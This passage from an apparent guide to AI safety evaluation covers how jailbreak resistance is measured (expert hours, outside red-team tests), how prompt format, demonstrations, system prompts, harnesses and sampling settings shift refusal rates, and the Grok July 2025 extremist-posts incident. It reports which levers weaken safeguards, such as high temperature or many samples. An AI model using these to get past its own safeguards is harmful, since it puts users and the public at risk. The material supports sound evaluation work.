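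A low attack success rate could also mean that the attacker was ineffective. The best check is to run the same attacker against a weaker system and see whether it succeeds. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a shared toolkit that ran several hundred thousand prompts against models from different companies and found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest. A shared toolkit can show whether one company's model is better protected than another's, which developers can't learn from their usual comparison of a new model with their own previous one. Two models that both withstand the toolkit may still differ in how well they resist someone who studies each one closely.

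### Six hours with GPT-5.5

Human experts can invent attacks that no automated system has tried. Their results are often reported as the time an attack took, usually the hours of work needed to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert got past the biological safeguards of one in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past those of the other took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

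Each of those times comes from a single search, so "40 times harder" is a very rough estimate. The improvement is probably real. If two systems were equally hard to break and the chance of success were the same in every hour, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first in only about one in 41 comparisons.

The institute's later test of GPT-5.5 shows that the result of a safeguard test can depend on how much effort goes into the attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak drew forbidden answers to every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. If the experts had stopped after an hour, the institute might well have reported that the safeguards held. The experts had also built a custom harness for the attack.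 OpenAI later wrote that safeguard tests that ignore such resources may support only a narrower claim about resistance to simpler prompting.

OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. The institute couldn't check whether the final setup worked because the version OpenAI sent back had a configuration problem. Other outside teams had also attacked the model, and OpenAI says the launch version blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak those teams had found. Those attacks were known by then, so blocking them is weak evidence that the safeguards would block new ones. The card doesn't show whether the released version would have withstood another six hours of attacks by the same experts.

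The card gives the attackers' skill and time, but not how many attempts they made or whether they could lose their accounts. The six-hour figure is again a single measurement. If the chance of success is constant over time, the average time to a jailbreak could plausibly be anything from under two hours to more than 200. A second team starting from scratch would narrow that range considerably.

### Searches that find nothing

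Anthropic gave three outside companies the same example tasks for Opus 5, with these results:

| Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 100 hours | Completed one task with prompting specific to it; found no new universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 16 hours, plus an automated attacker | Completed no tasks |
| Gray Swan | Automated attacker, 150 attempts per task | Completed no tasks |

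The hours spent without finding a universal jailbreak give a rough lower bound on the average time needed to find one. If the chance of finding one is the same in every hour and the average search takes m hours, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−T/m). Setting this to 5% gives m ≈ T/3. So 100 hours without a universal jailbreak suggests that the average is at least 33 hours for a team like Trajectory Labs, while 16 hours suggests only that it is at least five. A system that took six hours to break on average would survive a 16-hour test about 7% of the time.

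Real searches don't follow this formula exactly, because a team learns as it goes and may run out of ideas. The formula is mainly useful for showing how little a short search can rule out. The two human efforts shouldn't be added together if both teams tried the same ideas.

Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for either Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the top level of its draft scale, for jailbreaks that are easy to find, easy to use, work on many tasks and unlock abilities well beyond existing tools. The claim does not rule out less serious jailbreaks, such as the one that completed a single task.

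For Astra, OpenAI hired four private companies and gave them more information than the public gets, including which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Their failure is more reassuring because they had this extra information, but OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they worked, so readers can't compare the result with the 100 hours for Opus 5 or the six for GPT-5.5.

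### If experts always win

The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of its trends report, and these jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. OpenAI also thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. This evidence gives some support to the objection that testing safeguards is pointless because skilled attackers with enough time always succeed.

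This is a good argument against claiming that nobody can break the safeguards, but a poor one against measuring how much a break costs. If expert labor costs $150 an hour, a six-hour attack costs $900 and a 100-hour attack costs $15,000. A criminal who expects to make $5,000 would pay for the first but not the second, even though both eventually work. Universality also matters, because a criminal can spread the cost of a universal jailbreak over many crimes but would have to pay again for each new task if the jailbreak worked on only one.

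A better objection is that only the first attacker has to spend time finding a jailbreak. Once someone publishes it, a novice can copy it in minutes. Anthropic's scale accounts for this by giving a public technique the full score for discoverability. A technique that takes months of specialist work or stays confidential scores zero. The time to a first jailbreak should therefore be reported with an estimate of how quickly the developer can detect and fix one. If the model's weights are published, the developer can't make such a fix.

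Safeguards that only delay misuse still have some value. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems give defenders time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available. It also found that more capable models don't automatically have stronger safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Robustness seems to depend mostly on how much work a developer puts into safeguards, which is a reason to keep measuring it.

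Expert hours may become a worse measure of attack effort as machines do more of the attacking. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, expressed as time on Nvidia's older A100 chip. That figure counts only the computing used by the model under attack, and would cost $400,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The attackers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, so an outsider would probably have needed more. But OpenAI says its attackers are becoming more efficient, so the same search should get cheaper. Reporting only staff hours would miss most of the effort in a search like this.

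The expense of breaking a safeguard is least reassuring when the attacker is rich and needs to succeed only once. A state could easily pay for 100 hours of expert work, or 10,000. A developer worried about states can't rely on a filter that withstood two or three weeks of one person's work, and has to consider restricting who can use the ability at all.

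## Checking the effect of question format, demonstrations and system prompts

Two testers could use the same model, questions and standard and still report different scores because they wrote the prompt differently. For example, one of them might have offered answer options, added three worked examples or left out the system prompt.

### Removing the answer options

Researchers first studied the effect of prompting choices on scores in tests of ability. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that small changes to a prompt's layout could shift the scores of models at the time. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras of Harvard University, examines how much safety scores depend on such choices.

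In one part of the study, Gringras asked five models the same 220 questions in two formats, one where the model picked a lettered option and one where it answered in its own words. Gringras fixed the design before collecting the data but treats this part as exploratory.

| Test | A good answer | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply agree with the user's opinion | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
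| TruthfulQA | Avoids a common misconception | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | Avoids a social stereotype | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | Is correct | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | Is correct | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety tests, the models looked about 5 to 20 points safer without answer options. They did worse on MMLU, so open-ended questions don't raise every score.

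The format can also change which model looks less sycophantic, and therefore which one a company choosing on that basis would pick. With answer options, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often, at 57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Without them, Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0%.

However, the comparison is confounded because a program read the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The gaps could come from the models' behavior, lenient judging, or both. Gringras had a language model audit 30 of the open-ended BBQ answers, and it found no lenient judgments. But zero errors in 30 is compatible with an error rate of almost 10%, which would be enough to produce the whole gap on BBQ. It is harder to attribute the 19.6-point gap on sycophancy to lenient judging.

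For a claim about ordinary use, open-ended questions seem the better default, because people rarely give a chatbot lettered options. The tester then has to check the judge that scores the answers against human readers. Wording matters even within one format. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports an experiment with 22 ways of building the prompt for tests such as BBQ. The choice of prompt was the main source of variation in the fairness scores, ahead of randomness between runs.

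### A harness that changed the question

The largest part of *Safety Under Scaffolding* tests whether safety scores change when a model receives questions through a harness. Gringras preregistered this part, recording the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. It covers 60,112 scored answers from six models by six companies, in the versions available in February 2026. The questions came from BBQ, TruthfulQA, the sycophancy test, and a mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench, which check that a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound alarming.

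Each model answered the questions directly and through three harnesses:

- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator.
- A critic, in which the same model, with different instructions, reviews the first answer and the model may revise it once.
- Map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers them in separate calls and then combines the results.

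The models gave safe answers to 75.9% of the questions when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Gringras had decided beforehand to treat differences within two points as negligible, and ReAct and the critic both met that test. With map-reduce the figure fell by 7.3 points to 68.6% (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1 points), which is about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

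Much of the fall seems to have occurred because the calls that handled the pieces didn't include the answer options. The final call included the whole question again, but the model had to choose an option using notes written without them.

Gringras tested this explanation on 200 questions by adding the options to every call. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce and the added options. Adding the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models but none of it for Llama 4. The added text also changed the prompts in other ways, so the experiment can't show exactly how much of the loss came from the missing options alone.

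The harness had partly replaced the test with a different one, so the 7.3 points don't show that the models became more prejudiced or less truthful. But a company that ran similar multiple-choice tasks through the same harness would still get the worse answers.

The pooled results also hide large differences between models. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the overall score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6's score fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The gap between the best and worst of the five models shrank from 38 points to 16, so testing them only through map-reduce would make them look much more alike than they are when answering directly.

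The critic's near-zero average also masks differences between questions. On BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. It rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions where the passage doesn't settle the matter and the right answer is that nobody can tell. The critic apparently made the models more reluctant to commit to an answer, which helps only when the passage doesn't contain one.

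A further experiment suggests that the instructions, rather than the extra calls, lowered accuracy. Gringras kept the number of calls the same and made the instructions to look for bias progressively stronger. Accuracy on BBQ stayed within four points of the direct result for every model when the instructions were minimal, but aggressive instructions lowered it for all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2.

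The whole study calls for caution because Gringras built the software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. But the map-reduce effect is still 5.6 points when Opus is left out. The study is also limited to bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, and did not test whether format has similar effects on hacking, biology or scheming tests.

### When the scorer makes the finding

A tester can also change a result without running the model again. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras detected refusals by searching for certain words and phrases. The later version used a language model as the judge, as the preregistration had specified.

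The two scorers agreed poorly on 11,622 answers, at 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With the keyword scorer, four of the study's five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or overstated. One result for DeepSeek would have been a fall of 14.2 points instead of a rise of 3.6, and information would have seemed to leak between calls in 39.3% of cases instead of 4.4%. The fifth finding, that map-reduce reduced unnecessary refusals, was similar with both scorers, at 15.3 points with keywords and 13.7 with the judge.

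Harnesses make keyword scoring less accurate because they produce long answers that include the model's intermediate steps. If an agent writes "I can't see the file yet, so I'll open it", a keyword scorer could count this as a refusal even though the agent is continuing with the task. Keyword scoring may therefore show a difference between two harnesses when only the amount of text has changed.

A judge model's scores also need checking. Gringras compared the main judge with a second model on 3,451 scored rows, and they agreed on 94.7%. This suggests the scoring is consistent, but both models could make the same mistakes.

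### What demonstrations teach

Demonstrations in a safety test show the answer format and may help with the task, but they also suggest what conduct the tester expects. A tester who is only trying to fix the format can easily change that suggestion by accident.

Even the pattern of correct letters in the demonstrations can affect a model's score. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers took the five examples that usually come before MMLU computer science questions and rearranged the options so that the correct answer always had the same letter. This changed the scores of smaller models significantly and had some effect on larger models.

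In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) show that earlier turns of a conversation can strongly affect a model's behavior. They gave seven open models 400 harmful requests in simulated settings such as a bank and an email account. Before each request, the model completed between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks unrelated to safety. All seven models were 9 to 52 points safer after 20 tasks than after none. A single ordinary task raised Llama 3.1 8B's safety rate from 5.7% to 38.8%.

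Most agent safety tests present the harmful request first, so they measure models when they are least safe. Those results are useful for a claim about attackers, who can always open a new session, but they may overstate the danger in a long working session. The experiment did not include the largest models from the leading companies, so the size of the effect in them is unknown.

The same researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with short agreeable sentences, such as an offer to help. After 20 of these, Llama 3.1 8B's safety score on AgentHarm, a set of harmful agent tasks, rose from 35% to 91%, but its score on API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, fell from 78% to 50%. The examples had taught the model to reply in words instead of using its tools, so it had less chance to do harm. A tester who looked only at the safety score would have preferred these fake replies to examples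 in which the model had really completed the earlier tasks, which raised its API-Bank score from 79% to 87%.

Examples of refusals have a similar drawback. Sun and colleagues found that these examples made models safer on average, but also led them to refuse legitimate tasks and left them worse at using tools. In some cases, safety fell sharply.

Experiments that vary the number, choice and order of examples don't give a general rule:

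- Number: On a test of safety law, *SafeLawBench* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused much less often with two examples than with one, without a comparable gain in accuracy. Vicuna 7B, a much smaller model, refused more often as examples were added.
- Choice: *FLEX* (2025) tested prompts designed to bring out social bias. Unbiased examples usually helped, but they made Llama 2 13B considerably worse. Biased examples made the same model worse too, although it had been robust without any examples.
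- Order: *Order Matters* (2025) separates order from choice by keeping the set of examples fixed while shuffling it, then keeping the order rule fixed while changing the set.

Giving a model many examples can also weaken its refusals, as Dai and Patel (2026) discuss in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* They found that later examples had more influence than earlier ones. Adding ordinary, harmless examples made two of their four models more likely to refuse and one slightly less likely, with no clear effect on the fourth.

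Most of these models are small or old, so the exact numbers won't apply to current ones. The more useful result is that the effects vary in direction, so a tester can't assume that harmless examples are neutral or that examples of good conduct make every model safer.

### Safer, or just more willing to refuse

A safety instruction in the system prompt usually makes a model refuse more harmful requests. The model may have become better at recognizing them, or it may now refuse more requests of every kind.

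Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Then:

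- d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. Higher is better.
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] measures reluctance to refuse. A lower value means that the model refuses more readily.

Researchers gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt, such as instructions to answer directly, refuse harmful requests or ask for clarification. Each kind had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with added instructions for what to do when in doubt. The requests stayed the same for each model.

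Switching from the "answer" prompts to the "refuse" prompts lowered c from 0.553 to 0.302, and c fell for all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, this would mean refusing about 82% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and 7% of safe requests instead of 4%. The effect on d′ was smaller and varied between models. More detailed instructions also lowered c, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for prompts with a fallback, but didn't reliably change d′.

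The evidence is much better for open models than for the strongest commercial ones. Ten open models answered 850 requests under each prompt, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30. A small language model sorted the answers into refusals and other responses, and a human who checked 105 of them agreed with 68.6% of its labels. Many of the disagreements were about answers that offered safe help instead of just refusing.

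In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a safety prompt mainly made a model more cautious. Refusals of unsafe requests rose from 59.0% to 78.5%, but refusals of safe requests also rose, from 13.2% to 24.0%. By the formulas above, c fell from 0.44 to −0.04, while d′ rose only from 1.34 to 1.50, a difference that could easily be chance with 450 prompts. That may be a good trade for a medical chatbot and a bad one for a search tool, but a developer who reported only the refusals of unsafe requests would hide the increase in refusals of safe ones.

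### Prompts that interact

Safety prompts can make it much harder to get around a model's refusals. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested mostly small models against known jailbreaks. With no safety prompt, Qwen3 8B gave safe answers 75.6% of the time on the AdvBench benchmark. A prompt describing the model as a safe assistant raised this to 98.8%, and one describing its task as giving safe answers raised it to 93.1%.

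They then added three examples to each prompt and concluded that examples strengthen the first kind of prompt and weaken the second. The evidence for the weakening is stronger. In the worst case, three ordinary questions and answers lowered one model's safety from 96.5% to 75.3%. The average gain reported for the first kind leaves out a reasoning model that got worse, although the average loss for the second kind includes it. With all five models included, ordinary examples improved the first kind by only about 0.1 points on AdvBench, and the average effect across four benchmarks was slightly negative for both kinds.

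System prompts interact with the user's wording as well. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports how much of what it should have caught Gemini 3 Flash did catch on a security task, using neutral and security-minded versions of both prompts:

| System prompt | Neutral user prompt | Security-minded user prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Security-minded | 98.5% | 85.7% |

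On average, the system prompt made a difference of 32.0 points and the user prompt only 0.9. The user prompt's average is small because two larger effects nearly cancel. Security-minded wording from the user helped by 14.6 points under the neutral system prompt and hurt by 12.8 under the other. A tester who tried this wording under only one system prompt would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

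When a tester gives a model a persona, the result can depend on the method. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a highly conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest when researchers described it in the prompt, but the least safe when they produced it in Llama 3.1 8B by altering the model's internal activity. A result from one method shouldn't be used to support a claim about the other. Similarly, if a model misbehaves after the tester has told it in the system prompt to pursue a goal at any cost, the tester should repeat the run without that instruction before making a claim about the model's ordinary behavior.

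Testers also need to confirm that the system prompt reaches the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the critic and the step that split up questions used their own instructions in place of the benchmark's. In all ten cases of a separate trial, the benchmark's system prompt stopped another harness from working properly.

### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, the chatbot Grok posted right-wing extremist statements on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed the instructions given to the model rather than the model itself.

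Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's account that an update to other software mistakenly brought outdated instructions into Grok's prompt late on July 7. The instructions stayed active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. According to The Decoder, xAI said these instructions led Grok to copy the tone and context of posts on X, even when the posts were extremist.

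xAI had also been changing Grok's system prompt on purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that a new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if it could substantiate them. The Decoder describes tests in which The New York Times asked Grok the same kinds of political questions as the prompt changed. By July 11, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. On social topics such as abortion they still leaned left, so the instructions hadn't overridden everything the model had learned in training.

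The episode isn't a controlled experiment, since the deliberate and accidental changes came within days of each other. The explanation for the worst posts also comes from xAI, the company responsible for them. But if that explanation is right, even a thorough safety test of the underlying model could have missed the problem, because the harmful instructions were added to the product afterward. A claim about a product therefore needs rechecking whenever the complete prompt changes, including the parts that other software adds.

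### Changing one thing at a time

A tester can find out how much a result depends on these choices without trying every combination:

1. Write down the verdict that the test is meant to support, such as "the product refuses at least 90% of these harmful requests."
2. Fix a baseline. For a claim about ordinary use, this is the released product with its own system prompt. Run it twice to see how much the score changes by chance.
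3. Choose the variations before seeing any results. Include at least one other wording, the other answer format if the test has one, a run with and without demonstrations, and a run with no system prompt.
4. Change one factor at a time and use the same questions every time. Include harmless requests, so that a general increase in refusals doesn't look like better judgment.
5. Score the saved baseline answers with a second scorer, and have people read the answers on which the scorers disagree.
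6. Report the lowest and highest scores, and say whether any variation changes the verdict.

*What You Prompt Is What You Get* (Caut, Zenebe and colleagues, 2026) suggests keeping a "prompt card" that records the system prompt and how the developer chose any examples. With this record, others can repeat the baseline and add variations the tester didn't think of.

Suppose a developer tests an invented chatbot with 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones.

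| Condition | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: product's system prompt, no examples | 94.0% | 5.2% |
| Different wording | 93.4% | 5.4% |
| Three examples added | 94.7% | 8.1% |
| No system prompt | 89.1% | 2.9% |
| Baseline answers, second scorer | 92.8% | 5.0% |

The scores for harmful requests range from 89.1% to 94.7%, a spread of 5.6 points. Adding examples gives the highest score but also makes the chatbot refuse more harmless requests. Changing the scorer lowers the score by 1.2 points but does not change the verdict. Removing the system prompt does change the verdict, because the 95% interval becomes about 87% to 91%, which is no longer entirely above 90%.

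Using the same requests makes that comparison more precise. Say the chatbot refused 63 requests only with the system prompt and 14 only without it. The net loss is 49 requests, or 4.9 points, and the standard error is

√(63 + 14 − 49²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0086, or 0.86 points.

The 95% interval for the loss therefore runs from about 3.2 to 6.6 points. With two separate sets of 1,000 requests, it would run from about 2.5 to 7.3 points. The 77 requests whose results changed are the most worth reading, since they may show which kinds of request have results that depend on the system prompt.

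The developer can make the 90% claim about the chatbot, but not about the model when programmers call it directly without a system prompt. For a best-effort claim, the developer would instead use the variation that draws out the most ability and confirm the result on new tasks. For an adversarial claim, the weakest condition that an attacker could bring about matters most. The 89.1% figure is relevant to that claim if the developer also sells direct access to the model, but not if attackers can't remove the system prompt.

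Changing one factor at a time can miss effects like the one in the Gemini test, where the user's wording helped under one system prompt and hurt under the other. The tester should therefore also run every combination of the two most influential factors. With two versions of each, that takes four runs, and the one-at-a-time tests already include three of them.

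## Checking the effect of sampling settings, repeated attempts and token budgets

A model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next, even when given the same prompt, because software picks each word partly at random. Results also depend on how many tries the tester allows and how much text the model can generate in each.

### Temperature and top-p

Suppose a model has just read a harmful request. It gives three possible first words these scores: 5 for "I", which usually begins a refusal, 2 for "Here" and 1 for "Sure". At temperature t, each word's probability is:

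P(word) = e^(score/t) / the sum of e^(score/t) over all the words

| First word | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 99.7% | 93.6% | 73.6% |
| Here | 0.2% | 4.7% | 16.4% |
| Sure | under 0.1% | 1.7% | 10.0% |

At temperature 0, the software picks the word with the highest score. With a top-p of 0.8 applied after the temperature, every answer at temperature 1 starts with "I", because that word alone has more than 80% of the probability. At temperature 2, "I" no longer reaches 80%, so the software also keeps "Here", and about 18% of answers start with it.

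Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that the first words of an answer matter because safety training mostly shapes the opening. They took the prompts that seven open models refused at temperature 0 and reran them at temperature 2. Depending on the model, 84% to 98% of the refusals persisted. With ten samples per prompt, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. Some of the prompts were harmless and only sounded alarming, so not all of these answers were dangerous. Few ordinary users set the temperature to 2, but an attacker who can set it might.

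Within the more usual range, a higher temperature can make a model's answer to a given request less predictable without making the model more compliant overall. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures, and had a judge model label each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. On average, the label changed between runs for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Yet full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, possibly because some answers had become less coherent.

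The instability was also concentrated in certain subjects. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm.

Other measurements of the effect of sampling settings vary widely. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* cites a 2024 study in which changing only the sampling settings moved open models' safety rates from near zero to over 95%. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased one Qwen model's attack success rate only slightly, from 87.4% to 90.1%. A tester therefore has to measure the effect on the model being tested and can't apply a correction from another model.

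Many researchers test at temperature 0 to keep random noise out of their comparisons. Tests of ordinary use still need the product's default settings, and adversarial tests need whatever settings the attacker could choose.

### Why temperature zero still varies

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should make its output repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two words have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks,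 and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

The company asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then his birthplace was "Queens, New York" in 992 and "New York City" in eight. With software that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout, though in a separate speed test this software took at least 60% longer. Testers who reach a model through a company's public service usually can't change the software it runs on, so they need repeated runs even at temperature 0.

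The judge that scores the answers also adds noise. Larsen found 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer all five times at temperature 0. For nine of these requests, the judge labelled the identical answers inconsistently.

### Faults in the service that runs the model

Provider faults can change scores noticeably. For *why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and every model's scores depended on the provider. Some providers cut answers off below the length they advertised, and others returned empty replies. In one case the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, so gpt-oss 120B performed the same at all three levels.

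In a test of dangerous abilities, faults like these usually make a model look safer, since an unfinished exploit is scored as a failure. The tester should check why each run ended, repeat those that ended in a technical error, and confirm that the model uses more tokens at high reasoning effort than at low.

Epoch AI found that four common programs for running GPQA-Diamond had default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. When it varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, the standard error of a single score is about three points, so chance could explain the whole range.

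### The chance of at least one success

The formula for at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^k, holds because k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. It applies to one prompt. For a whole test, the tester has to average it over prompts, and the answer depends, as in Gray Swan's attack test, on how the successes are distributed. Compare a model that succeeds 2% of the time on every prompt with one that always succeeds on 2% of prompts and never on the rest:

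| Attempts per prompt | 2% chance on every prompt | 2% of prompts always succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% |

A single run of the test isn't enough to distinguish these models. For a given average, the first column shows the highest possible result and the second shows the lowest. If we know only that the average is 2%, the result for 100 attempts could be anywhere from 2% to 87%.

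Real tests fall in between. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, looked at repeated attempts at maths problems and at jailbreaks. On each problem the chance of total failure shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over problems usually improved much more slowly, following

−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b depend on the model and the test. The reason is that a few problems have extremely low success rates and hold back the average long after the others have been solved. Suppose b is 0.5 and pass@k has reached 37%. Four times as many attempts would raise it to 61%. If all the problems were equally hard, the same increase would raise it to 84%.

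Very large numbers of attempts can reverse a safety ranking. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each model. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. At temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them within 10,000 samples. Llama looked safer than Qwen 2.5 7B with few samples per request, but less safe after 1,000.

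With so many samples, the judge's mistakes also accumulate. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as harmful even for a perfectly safe model. The judge in this experiment can't have made mistakes that often for every model, because it flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo 3 7B. But people should still read some of the flagged answers, as with rare failures in real traffic.

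Angell and colleagues also found a cheaper way to estimate these small probabilities. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then give each answer a weight to correct for the change:

estimated risk = the average of h(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, P(x) is the original model's probability of writing x, and Q(x) is the altered model's. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

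### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to measure a success rate and put it into the formula. This gives an answer that is too low on average, which is the wrong direction for a safety test. The standard remedy, from Chen and colleagues in 2021, is to run each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes c. Then

pass@k for the task = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

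where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success. The tester then averages the results over the tasks.

For example, if a model solves a task in 2 of 20 runs, the estimate of pass@10 is 1 − C(18, 10)/C(20, 10) = 1 − 43,758/184,756 ≈ 76%, while putting the 10% success rate into the simple formula gives 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%. The estimator is unbiased for independent runs, but it can still be noisy. If the number of runs, n, equals the number of attempts, k, the estimate for each task can only be 0 or 1, so it helps to make n much larger than k.

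### Choosing a summary for each standard

The same set of runs can give very different headline numbers.

| Standard | Summary | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Typical-user | Mean over runs | It estimates how often a user meets the outcome |
| Best-effort, when a success is easy to recognize | Pass@k | An attacker can run ten exploits and keep the one that works |
| Best-effort, when it isn't | Majority vote | A user who can't check the answers can still take the most common one |
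| Adversarial | Worst case within the allowed attempts | One success is enough for the attacker |

Majority voting can improve accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question is right 68% of the time if the harness takes the majority of five independent answers. But voting is a poor way to score refusals, because a model that complies with a harmful request in 8 of 20 runs would count as refusing it.

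Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, based on how often a small sample gives the same majority label as all 20. But three samples will usually miss rare compliance. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, all three will miss it in about 86% of cases.

Some typical-user claims need a stricter summary than the mean. If a business plans to let an agent issue refunds unattended, it may care about pass^k, the share of tasks that the agent completes in all k runs. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each task on each run, and the runs are independent, it completes about 35% of tasks in all ten of ten runs.

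### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service. They set the temperature to 0 for every model that supports that setting. They measured consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do.

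Consistency was low for every model, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers' overall reliability score, which also covers the effect of rewording prompts and how well a model's confidence matches its results, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases while accuracy rose. The customer-service benchmark had just 26 usable tasks, and each benchmark was run with only one harness, so these results may not apply to other kinds of work.

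Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the same research group, explains why consistency across runs matters even when two agents have the same average score. A business can avoid giving an agent the tasks it always fails, but not if the agent fails on different tasks from run to run.

### What larger token budgets reveal

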